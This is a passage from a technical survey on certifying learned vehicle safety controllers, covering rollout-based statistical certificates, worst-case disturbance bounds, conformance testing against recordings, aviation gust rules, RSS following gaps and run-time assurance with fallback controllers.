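*Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (Xu, Serry and colleagues, 2025) uses this argument for a simple car model with three state variables. All 1,000 rollouts avoided the obstacles and reached the target, and the paper concludes that a future run will do so "at 99.9% confidence".

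That figure is an average over every possible set of 1,000 rollouts, including sets with failures. It is weaker than it sounds, because if the true failure share were exactly 0.1 per cent, 1,000 rollouts would still all succeed 37 per cent of the time. By the formula above, 1,000 successes support a failure share below 1.4 per cent at β = 10⁻⁶.

### What the failure share leaves out

In all these certificates, ε is a share of the sampled cases, not a failure rate per hour. Each case is one run from one starting state and may last only a few seconds. If a car meets 100 such situations an hour and fails in one of every 1,000, it fails about once every ten hours. If an aircraft system has the same failure share but meets such a situation once in 1,000 flights, it fails once in a million flights. To convert ε into an hourly rate, engineers also need to know how often these situations arise in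 service, which rollouts do not measure.

Suppose an aircraft system faces one encounter per flight and must meet the target that Butler and Finelli considered, one failure in a billion flights. Then ε must be 10⁻⁹, which takes about 14 billion rollouts. Xu and colleagues simulated each rollout in about 0.025 seconds on a laptop. At that speed, 13,809 rollouts take six minutes and 14 billion take 11 years. Many computers in parallel could finish much sooner, but the simulator would also have to be accurate about events that happen once in a billion flights.

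The certificate also applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the samples. Analysts often draw starting states uniformly from the learned safe set. Suppose the controller fails from every state in a region that makes up 0.1 per cent of that set, and from no other state. If a car starts in that region in 20 per cent of real cases, it fails in all of those cases, although the certificate is correct. If no region is more than k times as common in service as in the samples, the failure share in service is at most k times the certified bound ε, but finding k requires data from service.

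A safety filter makes this kind of mismatch likely. The simplest filter leaves the ordinary controller alone until the vehicle reaches the edge of the learned safe set, and then takes over. The states at the edge therefore matter most, but uniform sampling rarely tests them because they take up almost none of the set's volume. Learned value functions also tend to be wrong there. An analyst can sample the takeover states instead, but the result then depends on the controller that brought the vehicle to those states.

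### The disturbance that acts in a rollout

The most serious limitation of rollouts is that each one simulates only one specific disturbance, whereas the value function is defined by the worst disturbance within the bound.

The braking car is travelling at 20 m/s, 38 metres from the obstacle, with a push that can vary between 0 and 1 m/s². If the push stays at 1, as on a long hill, the car hits the obstacle at 4.5 m/s. If the simulator instead draws a new random push every tenth of a second, the pushes average about 0.5 and the car stops after about 36.4 metres, give or take 0.4. Fewer than one run in 100,000 ends in a crash, so an analyst who runs 13,809 rollouts from this state will almost certainly see no failure and will certify the state. The certificate is valid for pushes drawn this way, but it does not cover the constant push on a long hill, which makes the car crash.

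Xu and colleagues tested their car with an independent random disturbance at every step. The largest disturbances were three times the bound they had used in the design, which made the test more demanding, but such a test almost never produces a steady push in one direction.

A learned adversary is a harder test than random noise, but nobody knows how close it comes to the worst case. In the pursuit problem, Givens and colleagues tested several safety filters against two kinds of pursuer. One always turned towards the other aircraft as fast as it could, and the other used a trained DeepReach network to choose its moves. All the runs started from states that the grid solution showed to be safe, so a perfect filter would have avoided every collision.

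| Filter | Variables | Collisions, simple pursuit | Collisions, learned pursuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReach | 3 | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| MADR | 3 | 9.0% | 17.2% |
| ConDR | 3 | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| DeepReach | 6 | 3.4% | 9.8% |
| ConDR | 6 | 2.1% | 7.8% |

MADR is a version of DeepReach that also trains on simulated runs. With three variables, its collision rate nearly doubled when the learned pursuer replaced the simple one, while DeepReach's hardly changed. With six variables, even ConDR, the best of these filters, collided almost four times as often against the learned pursuer as against the simple one. Testing only against the simple pursuer would have greatly understated both MADR's collision rate with three variables and ConDR's with six, and a third pursuer might cause more collisions than either.

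The six-variable results also show that labelling states correctly does not ensure that a filter prevents collisions. ConDR mislabelled only 0.06 per cent of the unsafe states, but with its filter, 7.8 per cent of runs that began in safe states still had a collision. This is probably because the filter takes its control from the slope of the learned function, which can be wrong even where the function's sign, and so the label, is right.

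Searching directly for the worst disturbance is hard because each disturbance is a sequence of choices. If the push on the braking car can take only its two extreme values and can change every tenth of a second, a stop of 3.6 seconds allows 2³⁶ sequences, or about 69 billion. The worst sequence is obvious for this car, but often it isn't, as with the pilot's choices in the VerticalCAS benchmark.

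Finding the worst disturbance would be easy with the correct value function. Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues (2026) note in *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* that when the disturbance enters the equations linearly, checking the corners of its bound at each instant is enough. A disturbance with two independent components has only four corners. But a learned value function may give the wrong corner. To test the learned function, analysts need the worst disturbance, which they cannot find without the correct value function.

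A crash caused by an adversary is a valid counterexample to safety within the model. If the adversary causes no crash, either the vehicle is safe or the adversary is too weak to cause one.

### Allowing for every disturbance along one run

One good solution is to leave the disturbance out of the rollout and calculate how far any allowed disturbance could push the vehicle off course. Muenprasitivej and Aksaray do this for a wheeled robot that must reach a safe region within eight seconds without hitting an obstacle. The robot moves at up to 1 m/s. The disturbance can shift it at up to 0.02 m/s along each axis (0.028 m/s diagonally) and turn it at up to 0.01 radians per second.

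If the robot follows a fixed sequence of controls, its distance from the undisturbed path after t seconds is at most

r(t) = 0.028t + ½ × 1 × 0.01 × t².

The first term is the direct push from the disturbance. The second arises because a small heading error grows with time and sends the robot slightly off course. After eight seconds, r is 0.55 metres. A rollout counts as successful only if the undisturbed path stays at least r(t) away from every obstacle and ends at least r(t) inside the safe region. The robot then succeeds under every disturbance within the bound, so the rollout doesn't need to simulate an adversary.

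The general theorem assumes that a limit like r(t) is known, and Muenprasitivej and Aksaray prove such a limit for this robot. The certificate is still statistical, but only over starting states. For all but a fraction ε of them, the robot succeeds under every allowed disturbance. In another 4,000 simulations with random disturbances, the robot never hit an obstacle but twice failed to reach the safe region in time.

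The certified set is smaller as a result, covering about 78 per cent of the states from which the robot could succeed according to a grid solution. Part of the loss comes from assuming that the robot never corrects its course, although a real controller would detect the drift and steer back. The allowance also grows quickly with time. For a 16-second manoeuvre it would be 1.7 metres, which would leave little of a safe region with a radius of 2 metres.

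The method in this study is also limited to systems small enough to solve on a grid, because its network learned from 250 grid solutions. Its advantage is speed when new obstacles appear. On the finest grid tested, prediction and certification together took 3.1 seconds, compared with 26 seconds for the grid solver.

Li and colleagues use a similar allowance to certify whole regions without sampling. They start with an undisturbed run and use Lipschitz constants, which limit how much a function can change when its input changes. If one step of the motion can stretch the distance between two states by at most a factor L, and the disturbance adds at most b per step, then states that start within a distance e of each other are within

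Lᵗe + b(1 + L + … + Lᵗ⁻¹)

after t steps. If every state within that distance of the undisturbed run is safe, and all of them have reached the target by some step, the entire starting region is certified. The proof covers every disturbance within the bound, as long as the model and its constants are correct.

This allowance can grow fast. If L is 1.1, a starting distance grows about fourfold in 15 steps and 17-fold in 30, even without any disturbance. Li and colleagues therefore also offer a tighter method, which encloses the possible motions between linear bounds and solves a series of optimization problems to find the worst case. Both methods can run at least ten times a second and certify a ball of radius 0.1 around the current state.

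In the drone race, the only disturbance is an unpredictable part of the other drone's acceleration, up to 0.1 m/s². In the second task, a simulated highway manoeuvre with ten state variables, a car overtakes one vehicle while another approaches. Every test run from the certified set succeeded in both tasks, compared with 89 per cent of runs from the uncertified learned set in the drone race and 99 per cent in the highway task. The test disturbances were random, so these runs add little to the proof.

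Certifying a large region in advance takes much more computation than certifying the area around one state. Covering a 12-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 takes more than 244 million balls of radius 0.1. At ten balls a second, certifying them all would take over nine months.

### Checking the value function everywhere

Another solution is to check the value function directly, without simulating any runs. The equation includes the worst disturbance as a minimum over d, and for many vehicles a computer can find this minimum exactly at any given state by trying the corners of the disturbance bound. If V never exceeds the current margin l, and the residual has the conservative sign at every state and time, then V never overstates the true margin. The learned unsafe set then over-approximates the backward reachable tube, which accounts for every disturbance within the bound. The difficulty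 is verifying these conditions at every state.

Givens and colleagues designed ConDR to bring a network close to this condition. They build the first part into the network by always subtracting a positive amount from l. For the second part, training penalizes residuals on the dangerous side and aims for a safety margin m beyond zero. Another penalty stops the network from labelling every state as unsafe, which would be cautious but useless. A version trained without this penalty did exactly that.

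For every allowed disturbance, the exact solution of the shifted equation provably never exceeds the true value function and is at most mτ below it, where τ is the time remaining. But training only approximates the exact solution, and the trained networks still violated the condition at 1 to 3 per cent of sampled points, compared with 25 to 52 per cent for DeepReach and MADR.

If the largest violation anywhere were known to be δ, the analyst could restore the guarantee by raising the safety threshold from zero to δ times the horizon. Givens and colleagues estimate δ from 200,000 random points. Finding the worst disturbance no longer depends on chance, but the estimate still depends on which states are sampled. It holds for 99 per cent of the sampled domain with 99.9 per cent confidence, whereas the theorem needs a limit that holds everywhere, and the remaining 1 per cent could contain larger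 violations.

ConDR's caution rules out fairly few safe states. In the six-variable pursuit problem, it labelled 0.65 per cent of them as unsafe, about twice DeepReach's share. It also had fewer collisions than DeepReach in two other tests. The rate fell from 12.6 to 4.2 per cent for three cooperating vehicles, with nine state variables, and from 8.1 to 5.2 per cent for a 13-variable quadrotor avoiding a cylinder. Neither of these tests had an adversary, and some of the starting states may already have been unsafe.

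Formal verification can remove the remaining dependence on sampling. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) puts a verifier inside the training loop. The verifier must prove that every state in the learned safe set meets the safety rule and that the vehicle is still in the set one step later. Together these conditions make the set invariant. The training procedure first looks for whole regions where either condition fails and retrains the network on examples from them. When it stops finding such regions, it calls the verifier, which either proves both conditions or returns another counterexample.

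| System | State variables | Share of safe states certified | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 97% | 2 min |
| Unicycle | 3 | 95% | 21 min |
| Small racing car | 4 | 62% | 29 min |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 45% | 33 min |
| Robot arm | 6 | 70% | 29 min |

An earlier method, which searched for single counterexamples, failed to certify the racing car within 150 minutes. The value networks in these tests have only two layers of 32 neurons, whereas those in the ConDR experiments have three layers of 512.

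Most importantly for an assurance case, the verified model contains no disturbance. The proof also assumes that the fallback controller is fixed and that a second neural network exactly reproduces the closed loop's motion. Clement and colleagues suggest adding a margin for that network's errors. Engineers could in principle have the verifier treat the disturbance as an extra input, but this would make the calculation, which is already hard, more difficult. Simulated errors in the racing car's heading and in its view of the track caused no collisions in five test runs, but that is too few runs to support a strong conclusion.

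Muenprasitivej and Aksaray also describe work by Solanki and colleagues, who use automated logic solvers to limit the residual over the whole domain. This gives a sound set of safe states but does not certify the controller that the learned function produces.

For systems with few variables, engineers can use the learned function as a first guess and correct it on a grid. Tonkens and colleagues do this with two methods, one of which updates only the regions that need repair. They prove that the corrected function is safe under any disturbance within the bound. Because both methods need a grid, they cannot correct the function learned for the 13-variable quadrotor.

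| Work | State variables | Disturbance in the tests | Coverage of all disturbances within the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 3 | random at every step | none |
| Muenprasitivej and Aksaray | 3 | random, redrawn every 0.5 s | proved for all but a share ε of starts |
| Li and colleagues | 10, 12 | random | proved inside the certified set |
| Givens and colleagues | 3, 6, 9, 13 | two pursuers; none for 9 and 13 | proved for the exact solution only |
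| Clement and colleagues | 2 to 6 | simulated errors, racing car only | no disturbance in the verified model |
| Tonkens and colleagues | few enough for a grid | wind, on real vehicles | proved, apart from grid error |

Feng and colleagues have applied learned value functions to the largest systems so far. On a network problem with 80 state variables and a known solution, their method mislabelled about 2 per cent of the failing states as successes. But because their certificates are based on rollouts, the certificates cover only the disturbances that occurred in those rollouts.

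All these proofs assume the disturbance bound is correct. ConDR's margin m offers some protection if the model is slightly wrong. Givens and colleagues tested this by making the pursuer faster and the other aircraft slower than the filter assumed, by the same percentage. Collision rates stayed roughly level until that percentage reached the margin, then rose. A larger margin tolerated a larger error but made the computed unsafe set less accurate, so engineers have to know roughly how wrong the model could be before choosing a margin.

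## Assumed disturbance bounds compared with measured disturbances

A proof that covers every disturbance within a bound depends on how the bound was chosen. Often an expert makes a cautious estimate. The workshop report *SCAV'18* (2018) warns that relying on such estimates alone can drastically reduce confidence in a verification result. The alternative is conformance testing, in which engineers record the real vehicle's behavior, compare the recordings with the model, and make the bound just large enough to account for the differences.

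### Fitting a bound to recordings

The simplest quantity to measure is the one-step residual, the difference between the state the vehicle reached and the state the model predicted without a disturbance. Suppose the lane-keeping car is 10 cm to the right of the centre. The model predicts an offset of 5 cm one step later, but the recorded offset is 17 cm, so the residual is 12 cm. The smallest interval that contains every residual from a drive is a first estimate of the bound. With several state variables, the interval becomes a box. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) centres its disturbance set on this box, then chooses the size so that the reachable sets several steps ahead also contain the recordings.

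Engineers can't calculate residuals this way if the sensors miss part of the state. In *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) instead start with a fixed model and a list of possible errors, such as an unknown starting speed, a push on the vehicle or noise in a position sensor. They then solve a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem, to find how large each error must be for the model to cover every recording while keeping the reachable sets as small as possible.

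A model can "cover" measurements in several senses. Reachset conformance requires each measurement to lie in the model's reachable set for that moment. Trace conformance is stricter and requires the model to be able to reproduce each recorded sequence as a whole. In an example from Lützow and colleagues, a single push moves a resting pendulum left or right, and the pendulum is still on that side one step later. A recording that shows it on the left and then on the right passes the reachset test, because both positions are reachable at both times, but fails the trace test, because no run of the model produces that sequence.

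Simulation conformance requires the model to match internal states, such as speeds, as well as outputs. Reachset conformance is enough to transfer a proof from the model to the real system if the proof shows only that the measured outputs avoid an unsafe region. Requirements about the order of events need at least trace conformance. In tests on a simulated quadrotor, the sets for simulation conformance were about 1.7 times as wide as those for reachset conformance.

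### Recordings from real machines

Lützow and Althoff (2024), in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, tested the method on EDGAR, an automated road vehicle. They fitted the sets to 84 short recordings and checked them on 304 others that were somewhat longer. When the vehicle's dimensions were given, 98.9 per cent of the new measurements fell inside the reachable sets. A second version, which also estimated the wheelbase and steering ratio from the data, covered only 93.6 per cent, perhaps because it fitted the 84 recordings too closely.

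Enlarging the uncertainty sets by 20 per cent raised coverage to 99.2 and 97.6 per cent. Covering every measurement required sets three times the original size. Lützow and Althoff attribute this to outliers and suggest removing them from the data. Removing an outlier makes sense if a satellite receiver briefly lost its position, but if the road caused it, removal discards the kind of event that the bound is supposed to cover.

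The sets were large to begin with, because the allowance for position error was 2.8 in one coordinate and 1.8 in the other, presumably in metres. Tripling the first gives about 8.5 metres to either side, more than two motorway lanes. Nearly all of this was measurement error, and the fitted disturbances to the vehicle's motion were small. A better position sensor would therefore probably narrow the sets more than a better model of the car's motion.

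Part of a measured disturbance can come from what the model leaves out. In *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems*, Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021) recorded a robot arm with six joints for 33 minutes and 20 seconds. The simplest model needed an allowance of 2.2 radians per second squared for unexplained acceleration in the first joint. When they added the arm's speed estimator and communication delays of a few milliseconds to the model, the allowance fell to 0.76, so about two thirds of the apparent disturbance had come from the arm's own electronics and software.

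Liu and colleagues started a new test case at every sample, which gave 497,880 cases for each joint. These provide much less evidence than the same number of independent cases would, because neighbouring cases share almost all their data and every case comes from the same half hour with the same arm.

The fitted bound also depends on the controller running during the recording. Liu and colleagues found that optimizing a controller for too simple a model often produced one that would destabilize the real arm. Conformance does not guarantee that a controller that is stable on the model will be stable on the arm, and the recordings may never have excited the motion that causes the instability. They therefore fit the model, design a controller, run it on the arm and check whether the new recordings still conform, repeating this until they do. For a learned controller, this suggests rechecking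 conformance after every retraining, since new weights may lead the vehicle into manoeuvres that no recording contains.

*Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes* (2026) reports a test on a one-tenth-scale car, using 261 samples (about 26 seconds of driving) from three runs. The sets were meant to contain 90, 95 and 99 per cent of the measurements. On a separate run they contained 96.4, 98.2 and 98.2 per cent. The paper concludes that the guarantee held, although the last figure is below its target. One or two missed samples on a short run could explain the difference. A bound estimated from only one run was too tight to hold on other data.

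In *Staying on Spec*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) also had little data, which came from model ships in waves. They could not estimate from it how likely each disturbance was, so they took the observed extremes as the bound and treated every value in between as equally likely.

### What recordings cannot show

Lützow and colleagues state that exact conformance, which covers every situation the vehicle could meet, "cannot be certified from finite data". A bound fitted to the largest disturbance measured so far holds only until a larger one occurs. By the ranking argument behind conformal prediction, the chance that the next recording after n others contains a larger disturbance than any of them is 1/(n + 1).

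The paper's theorem extends this reasoning to a model with d adjustable error sizes. After n recordings, on average at least 1 − d/(n + 1) of new ones will conform. For the pendulum, d is 5, and 500 recordings guarantee that at least 95 per cent of new ones will conform, with less than one chance in a million of error. Raising the 95 per cent to 98 takes about 1,160 recordings. By the formula above, reducing the average share of failures to one in a billion would take five billion half-second recordings, or 79 years of continuous measurement.

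Like the certificates from rollouts, this guarantee covers only cases drawn in the same way as the samples. If engineers collect the samples during manoeuvres chosen to disturb the vehicle strongly, the guarantee does not extend to ordinary service. Similarly, a guarantee based on recordings made in summer does not cover icy conditions, however many recordings there are.

Processing the data can also narrow the guarantee. Lützow and colleagues tested their method on recordings from an industrial robot, and about 98 per cent of new cases conformed, slightly above the rate the theorem guarantees. But they had smoothed the signals first, so the guarantee covers only the smoothed signals, and smoothing might remove a sharp jolt.

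### How often random noise breaks a bound

Analysts can also set a bound by assuming that the disturbance follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution and cutting it off at some multiple of the standard deviation, σ. With a bound of 3σ, 0.27 per cent of values lie outside it. A controller that acts ten times a second is subject to 36,000 values an hour, so about 97 of them will exceed the bound. To expect only one exceedance in a billion hours, the analyst needs a bound of about 7.6σ.

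The 20 cm disturbance bound for the lane-keeping car can barely be increased. Pushes of up to w can carry the car 2w from the centre, and it reaches the lane marking at 42 cm, so w must stay below 21 cm. Suppose the pushes have a standard deviation σ of 6.7 cm, which makes the 20 cm bound three sigma, and each step lasts a tenth of a second.

| Bound on each push | Farthest offset | Proof of staying in lane | Exceedances |
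|---|---|---|---|
| 13 cm (2σ) | 27 cm | holds | 1,600 an hour |
| 20 cm (3σ) | 40 cm | holds | 97 an hour |
| 27 cm (4σ) | 53 cm | fails | 2.3 an hour |
| 51 cm (7.6σ) | 101 cm | fails | one in about a billion hours |

The widest bound this controller can tolerate is just under 21 cm, and pushes exceed 21 cm about 59 times an hour. A stronger controller that removed the whole offset at every step would keep the car within w of the centre, so the bound could be almost 42 cm, or 6.3σ. Pushes would then exceed it about once in 93,000 hours. This improvement assumes perfect measurements, because a controller that corrects the whole measured offset also adds the whole measurement error to the car's position.

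A push larger than the assumed bound voids the proof but need not cause an accident. A 25 cm push moves a centred car 25 cm off centre, well short of the lane marking, and the next correction halves the offset. To cross the marking, the car needs an extreme push or several strong ones in the same direction within a few steps. If the pushes are independent, the offset has a standard deviation of σ/√(1 − 0.5²), or 7.7 cm, so the marking is 5.5 standard deviations from the centre. The car crosses it about once in 570 hours, even though pushes exceed the 20 cm bound 97 times an hour.

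Successive pushes are rarely independent, however, because a gust lasts for many samples and a crosswind on a long bridge lasts for hundreds. Suppose the pushes have the same distribution as before but change so slowly that the car always settles at twice the current push. The average number of exceedances is still 97 an hour, because each sample is as likely as before to exceed the bound, but the exceedances now come in long runs. The car is over the marking whenever the push exceeds 21 cm, which is 0.16 per cent of the time, or about six seconds an hour. The exceedance count alone can't distinguish this car from the one that crosses the marking once in 570 hours.

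The normal distribution is also doubtful far from the mean. Suppose storms double σ during one hour in a hundred. In those hours, 7.6σ is only 3.8 times the current standard deviation, and pushes exceed it about five times an hour. Averaged over all hours, that is one exceedance in about 19 hours instead of one in a billion hours. The average number of pushes beyond 3σ rises only from 97 to 144 an hour, so an engineer who fits the distribution to everyday data could easily miss the problem.

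### Design gusts and random turbulence

Aircraft designers have an official figure for the wind. eCFR's *Gust and turbulence loads* gives the text of the American rule for large aeroplanes, 14 CFR 25.341. At normal operating speeds, the reference gust is 56 feet per second at sea level, 44 at 15,000 feet and about 21 at 60,000 feet. These are equivalent airspeeds, which correct for thinner air at altitude. The gust has a smooth profile,

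U(s) = (U_ds/2)(1 − cos(πs/H)),

where s is the distance the aircraft has flown into the gust and H is the distance to its peak, between 30 and 350 feet. The peak speed U_ds is U_ref × F_g × (H/350)^(1/6), where U_ref is the reference speed and F_g is a factor of at most 1 that depends on the aircraft and rises with altitude. The shortest gust is therefore about two thirds as strong as the longest. An aircraft flying at 400 feet per second passes through the longest gust in 1.75 seconds and the shortest in 0.15 seconds. Designers try a range of lengths to find the one that loads each part of the structure most.

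According to the FAA's *Dynamic Gust Loads* (2014), the reference gust speeds represent gusts that an aircraft meets once in 70,000 flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would meet about 43 such gusts annually. That is acceptable for a wing because the structure must normally withstand 1.5 times the load such a gust produces. A reachability proof has no such margin unless the analyst adds one. If the proof used the reference gust speed as its disturbance bound, gusts would reach or exceed the bound about 14,000 times in a billion flight hours.

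The rule for large rotorcraft, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Gust loads*, requires them to withstand gusts of only 30 feet per second. Both figures are design conventions for a class of aircraft, and actual gusts can exceed them.

The aeroplane rule also requires an analysis of continuous turbulence, using a random model with normally distributed gust speeds. The von Kármán spectrum specifies how much of the variation comes from long gusts and how much from short ones. The model has no largest gust, so a simulator that uses it will exceed any fixed bound if it runs for long enough. For some aircraft with strongly nonlinear behaviour, the rule sets the standard deviation at 40 per cent of a limit intensity. The limit intensity is 90 feet per second at sea level before applying F_g, so the standard deviation is 36 feet per second, and gusts exceed the limit intensity 1.2 per cent of the time.

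Measurements do not support extending the normal distribution to very rare gusts. For aircraft with engines on the wings, designers must also consider a vertical and a sideways gust together. The FAA reduces the strength of this pair by a further 15 per cent because data from an instrumented research aircraft showed that severe gusts are not normally distributed. The same finding means that a 7.6σ gust calculated from ordinary turbulence is a guess.

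Taking the peak gust speed as a bound and letting the wind vary freely within it is cautious because the worst-case calculation then allows instant reversals, which the smooth gusts in the rule never make. It is also optimistic, because it leaves out gusts even slightly stronger than the design value.

### Tyre grip

Friction is hard to bound from recordings because ordinary driving rarely approaches its limit. A car braking at 2 m/s² behaves almost the same on a dry road that would allow 8 m/s² as on a wet one that would allow 5 m/s². A model with either limit therefore passes a conformance test based on gentle braking, and the difference appears only in an emergency. Engineers need recordings of hard braking on the surfaces in the operational design domain, or some other way to detect a slippery road.

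A single bound for all surfaces is too restrictive. On ice, with a friction coefficient of about 0.1, a car can brake at no more than about 1 m/s². A car that had to allow for ice everywhere would have to leave 200 metres to stop from 20 m/s, even on a dry road.

### What other road users might do

The usual compromise for other people's behaviour is to assume only what is "reasonably foreseeable". Slides in *Overview of P2846* (2022), from a working group of the engineering body IEEE, contrast a driver who expects a pedestrian to jump sideways into the road at any moment with one who relies on experience of what pedestrians usually do. The resulting standard, IEEE 2846-2022, lists the assumptions that developers must consider in each type of situation. When a car is following another vehicle, they must consider how hard that vehicle might brake, and when it is beside a cyclist, the assumptions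 include how fast the cyclist might move sideways.

*Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) quotes a definition of reasonably foreseeable behaviour as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". It sets numerical limits on this behaviour using almost three hours of drone recordings from a university campus in Aachen, with 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. For each type of road user and situation, the limit is the largest value in the recordings.

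Some of the measured limits would be risky to use. The recordings contained 73 cases of a cyclist beside a car, and the largest sideways speed was 0.0 metres per second, so a safety model that used this limit would assume that cyclists never swerve towards a car. For pedestrians walking beside the road, the limit was 0.22 metres per second, much slower than walking pace. Crossing the road counts as a different situation with its own limits, so the low limit applies until the pedestrian turns towards the road, which is when a realistic limit matters most.

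Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that researchers at the company Mobileye proposed in 2017, turns such assumptions into distances. For one car following another, the minimum gap is

vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B).

The speeds of the following and leading cars are v and w, and ρ is the follower's response time. The follower may accelerate at a rate of up to a during that time and then brakes at b or harder, while the leader brakes at no more than B. The first three terms give the follower's stopping distance, and the last gives the leader's.

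Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, the response time is half a second, a is 2 m/s² and b is 4 m/s². The gap then depends heavily on the assumed limit for the leader:

| Leader's hardest braking, B | Minimum gap | Time gap at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 60 m | 2.0 s |
| 8 m/s² | 79 m | 2.6 s |
| 10 m/s² | 90 m | 3.0 s |

A car designed on the assumption that the vehicle ahead brakes at no more than 6 m/s² fits into normal traffic, but it may hit a vehicle that brakes at 8 m/s². Raising the assumed limit to 10 m/s² makes the car safer but requires a larger gap, which other drivers will keep filling, and the car must then drop back each time.

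Friction complicates the rule because the two cars may be on different surfaces. On packed snow, with a friction coefficient of about 0.3, neither car can brake harder than about 2.9 m/s². If both are on snow, a gap of 26 metres is enough, compared with the 79 metres calculated for a dry road. If the leader has reached a cleared stretch and brakes at 8 m/s² while the follower is still on snow, the follower needs 122 metres. The rule requires the follower to brake at 4 m/s², so it also assumes that the road has enough grip for that.

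A more basic objection is that RSS aims only to keep the automated car from causing a crash as long as everyone else stays within the assumed limits. That may be enough to assign blame, but passengers also care about crashes in which another driver exceeded the limits. Certad and colleagues cite a simulator study of RSS in which assertive driving was the most useful setting and still respected the safety boundaries. The study examined RSS's own parameters, so it can't show how often real drivers exceed them.

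According to IEEE's working group page, *WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, the standard also excludes errors in perception and prediction and does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. A companion guide, IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (2024), covers how to choose values for the assumptions, update them as a situation develops and validate them.

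Basing a bound on foreseeable behavior is sensible, because a car that prepared for everything physically possible could hardly pass oncoming traffic. But a proof that uses such a bound shows only that the car is safe if nobody brakes harder than, say, 8 m/s². The assurance case also has to include estimates of how often people brake harder than that and what happens when they do.

### Estimating the disturbance during operation

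A vehicle can estimate the current disturbance and adjust its bound, instead of using one bound for all conditions. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac and colleagues, 2017) applied this approach to a quadrotor that was learning to fly. It used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a curve to measurements and surrounds it with an uncertainty band, which is wider where there are fewer measurements. At each state, the 95 per cent band served as the disturbance bound. The quadrotor began with a cautious model, and its computed safe set grew as it collected data.

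*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) explains that the framework overrides the learning controller when the safety calculation requires it or when new measurements cast doubt on that calculation. In one experiment, a quadrotor retreated safely after researchers introduced a strong external disturbance. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) identifies the disturbance as wind from a fan. It adds that the quadrotor retreated to a smaller part of its existing safe set without recomputing the set at that point, which was fast but "overly conservative". The 2021 method instead updates the safe set, starting from a disturbance bound of 0.3 m/s² in either direction and then using a three-sigma band. This method was demonstrated in simulation.

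These methods treat the disturbance as a function of the state alone, so they assume that a quadrotor returning to the same height at the same speed will meet the same push. This is reasonable for the extra lift near the ground or the wind from a steady fan, but not for a passing gust. The Gaussian process also assumes that the disturbance varies with a certain smoothness from one state to the next. Its 95 per cent band applies to each state separately. If the errors at ten states were independent, all ten bands would contain the true disturbance 60 per cent of the time, or 97 per cent with three-sigma bands.

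Rober, Mahesh and colleagues (2023), in *Online Data-Driven Safety Certification for Systems Subject to Unknown Disturbances*, allow the disturbance to change with time. Their moving-horizon estimator repeatedly looks back over a short window of measurements and finds the states and disturbances that best explain them. It passes the disturbance's estimated mean μ and standard deviation σ to a forward reachability calculation. The analyst has to specify how much each can change in one step, Δμ and Δσ, and how many standard deviations to allow, γ. The disturbance k steps ahead is then within

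μ ± [γσ + k(Δμ + γΔσ)].

Rober and colleagues tested this on an unmanned boat 1.35 metres long. During a run they cut both thrusters to 30 per cent of the commanded output, and the boat slowed from 1 to 0.7 metres per second. The reachable sets soon shrank towards the boat, as they should at the lower speed. Computing 20 sets that covered the next eight seconds took about a millisecond. In a simulation where only the right thruster failed, the sets correctly showed the boat veering towards the unsafe region.

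The proof assumes that the estimates of μ and σ are already accurate and that neither μ nor σ changes faster than the specified limits. A sudden thruster failure temporarily violates both assumptions. One second after the failure, for example, half the measurements in a two-second window were taken before it, so the estimated mean has moved only about halfway to its new value. The method therefore offers no guarantee just after a failure. The calculation also takes the future steering commands from a single simulated run, so it does not cover the different commands that a disturbed boat would receive.

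Raising Δμ to allow for sudden changes soon makes the forecast useless. Suppose the lane-keeping car's current bound is 20 cm and the mean push can shift by 1 cm per step. The bound would reach 40 cm after twenty steps, almost twice what the controller can tolerate. If the mean could shift by 20 cm per step, the bound would reach 40 cm after one step.

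## Run-time checks with a fallback controller: experiments on cars and aircraft

In run-time assurance, an onboard computer checks each command just before the vehicle carries it out. The check starts from the current state, usually looks only seconds ahead, and requires no analysis of the learned controller. A proof made in advance has to cover every state the vehicle may meet, under a disturbance bound that may turn out too small or too large. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) say run-time assurance is emerging as the dominant way to enforce safety in real autonomous systems.

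### One check per control step

At each step, the learned controller proposes a command. A monitor calculates which states the vehicle could be in one step later if it applied that command, and checks whether the fallback controller could keep it safe starting from every one of them. If so, the command goes to the actuators; otherwise, the fallback controller acts.

Suppose the braking car is again travelling at 20 m/s, 45 metres from the obstacle, with a push of up to 1 m/s². The fallback controller brakes fully, at 6 m/s², which the worst push reduces to 5 m/s², so it needs v²/10 metres to stop from speed v. The learned controller commands an acceleration of 2 m/s², and the monitor checks every tenth of a second. Under the worst push, the first step takes the car to 20.3 m/s with 43.0 metres left. The fallback would need 41.2 metres to stop from there, so the monitor accepts the command.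 A second step at the same command could take the car to 20.6 m/s with 40.9 metres left, but the fallback would then need 42.4 metres. The monitor therefore rejects the command, and the fallback brakes from 43.0 metres, stopping the car about 1.8 metres short of the obstacle under the worst push.

The safety argument is an induction. Each accepted command leaves the fallback controller able to keep the vehicle safe, so it can take over if the next command is rejected. The argument does not depend on the network's weights, so developers can retrain the network without repeating the proof. Hobbs and colleagues count this among the main benefits, but they intend run-time assurance to add confidence, not to replace the need for some confidence in the main controller.

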